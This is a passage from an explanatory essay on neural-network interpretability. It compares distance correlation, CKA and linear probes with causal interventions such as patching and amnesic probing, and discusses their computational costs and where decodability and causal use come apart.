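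This explains the result for the stretched layer. When the penalty is on large weights, the readout relies on neurons that are already large, so 10v dominates the predictions and CKA with the label is low. When the penalty is only on the predictions, the readout can amplify a small neuron freely.

Their list of measures doesn't include distance correlation, but the same algebra covers it. With A and B as the centred distance tables,

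$$E\big[(Az)\cdot(Bz)\big]=\sum_{k,l}A_{kl}B_{kl}=n^2\,\mathrm{dCov}^2.$$

Up to a sign that cancels, Az predicts each input's value from the values of all the inputs, with more weight on those nearby. R² is therefore the normalised agreement between two distance-based predictors, averaged over random targets. These targets assign unrelated values to the inputs, so they are pure noise, which few researchers want to decode. Two layers can agree on average over such targets and still differ on the property a researcher wants to decode.

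Harvey and colleagues also show that a small Procrustes distance between suitably normalised layers guarantees similar readouts on average, but the converse doesn't hold. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) gives a practical example of similar readouts from dissimilar layers. Two models of atomic structures, ORB v2 and MACE, had a CKA below 0.4 at their final layers, yet linear probes predicted some physical properties about equally well from both.

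*The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) shows another difference between the two methods. Linear probes identified the category of a language model's instructions with at least 85 per cent accuracy at every layer of 14 models, where chance was 21 per cent. CKA between activations under different instructions stayed between 0.88 and 1. The study concludes that the models encode safety instructions without restructuring their computation, but a CKA near 1 doesn't show that the computation is unchanged. If an instruction added the same vector to every hidden state, a probe could detect it perfectly, while CKA and R would both be exactly 1 because they ignore shifts. Later nonlinear layers could still respond very differently.

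### What each method costs

Tikhomirova and Wulff's probing design covers 360 layers, 58 properties and three ways of extracting word vectors, which implies about six million regressions, including cross-validation, repetitions and shuffled controls. Distance correlation would need about 1,080 distance tables, one for each combination of layer and extraction method, plus one table for each property. Each layer's table could be reused for all 58 properties.

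| | Distance correlation | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Training | None | A model for each layer and property, plus controls |
| Labels | Needed only when the target is a labelled property | Always needed |
| Sample size | Time and memory grow with the square of the number of inputs | Wide layers need many examples or strong penalties on the weights |
| Specificity | Depends on all large variation in the layer | Can pick out one property and ignore the rest |
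| Main choices | Scaling of neurons, bias correction | Type of probe, penalty, control task |

The biggest practical difference is that distance correlation needs no labels. It can compare a layer with the input or with another network on unlabelled data, and *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) points out that a linear probe cannot be used there. With labels, a probe can separate classes even if the activations form no clusters.

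Probe accuracy can also reach its ceiling too early to distinguish later layers. In the same study, a probe that separated animals from objects in ResNet-152 levelled off at about layer 124. R could still change beyond that layer because it depends on how prominent the distinction is, as well as on whether a classifier can find it. The probe is the more direct test for choosing a layer to build a classifier on, which is why Ding and colleagues judged similarity measures by classifier performance.

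### Whether the network uses what a layer holds

Neither method shows whether the network uses a property. If the layer after (u, 10v) takes input only from the second neuron, flipping u has no effect on the output, even though a probe recovers u perfectly. If it takes input only from the first neuron, flipping u can reverse the output, even though R with u is 0.23. The probe's accuracy and R are the same in both networks, because neither calculation involves anything after the layer.

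Testing whether a model uses a property requires an intervention, in which a researcher changes the activations and observes the output. One common form is patching, which copies activations from one run into another, as Scott and colleagues did with ambiguous words. Another is amnesic probing, which erases a property from the activations and checks whether the model's predictions change. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) credits this method to Elazar and colleagues (2021).

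Patching often gives different results from probing. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the positions that contained objects changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those positions, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

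A probe's weights don't reliably identify what the network uses either. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a model's activations into many features and ranked them twice, once by how closely they matched the probe and once by how strongly the model's output responded to them. Removing features that ranked highly on both lists flipped the output substantially more often than removing the same number that only the probe relied on.

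Interventions can mislead too. Erasing one copy of a signal may change nothing if the network holds another, and artificial activations may push the network into states that no real input produces. According to the counting study, patching shows which positions influence the answer, but not whether they carry reliable information about the count or only pass on intermediate signals.

Interventions also take more computation, because each one requires running the rest of the network again. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, researchers commonly use probes to shortlist layers and then intervene on those.

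The shortlist can be too long to help. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a full probe scored 100 per cent at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, while single-layer interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. The shortlist can also leave out layers that matter. Ranking by probe accuracy would have missed the middle-layer positions in the counting models, so the interventions that follow a scan should include some layers with low scores.
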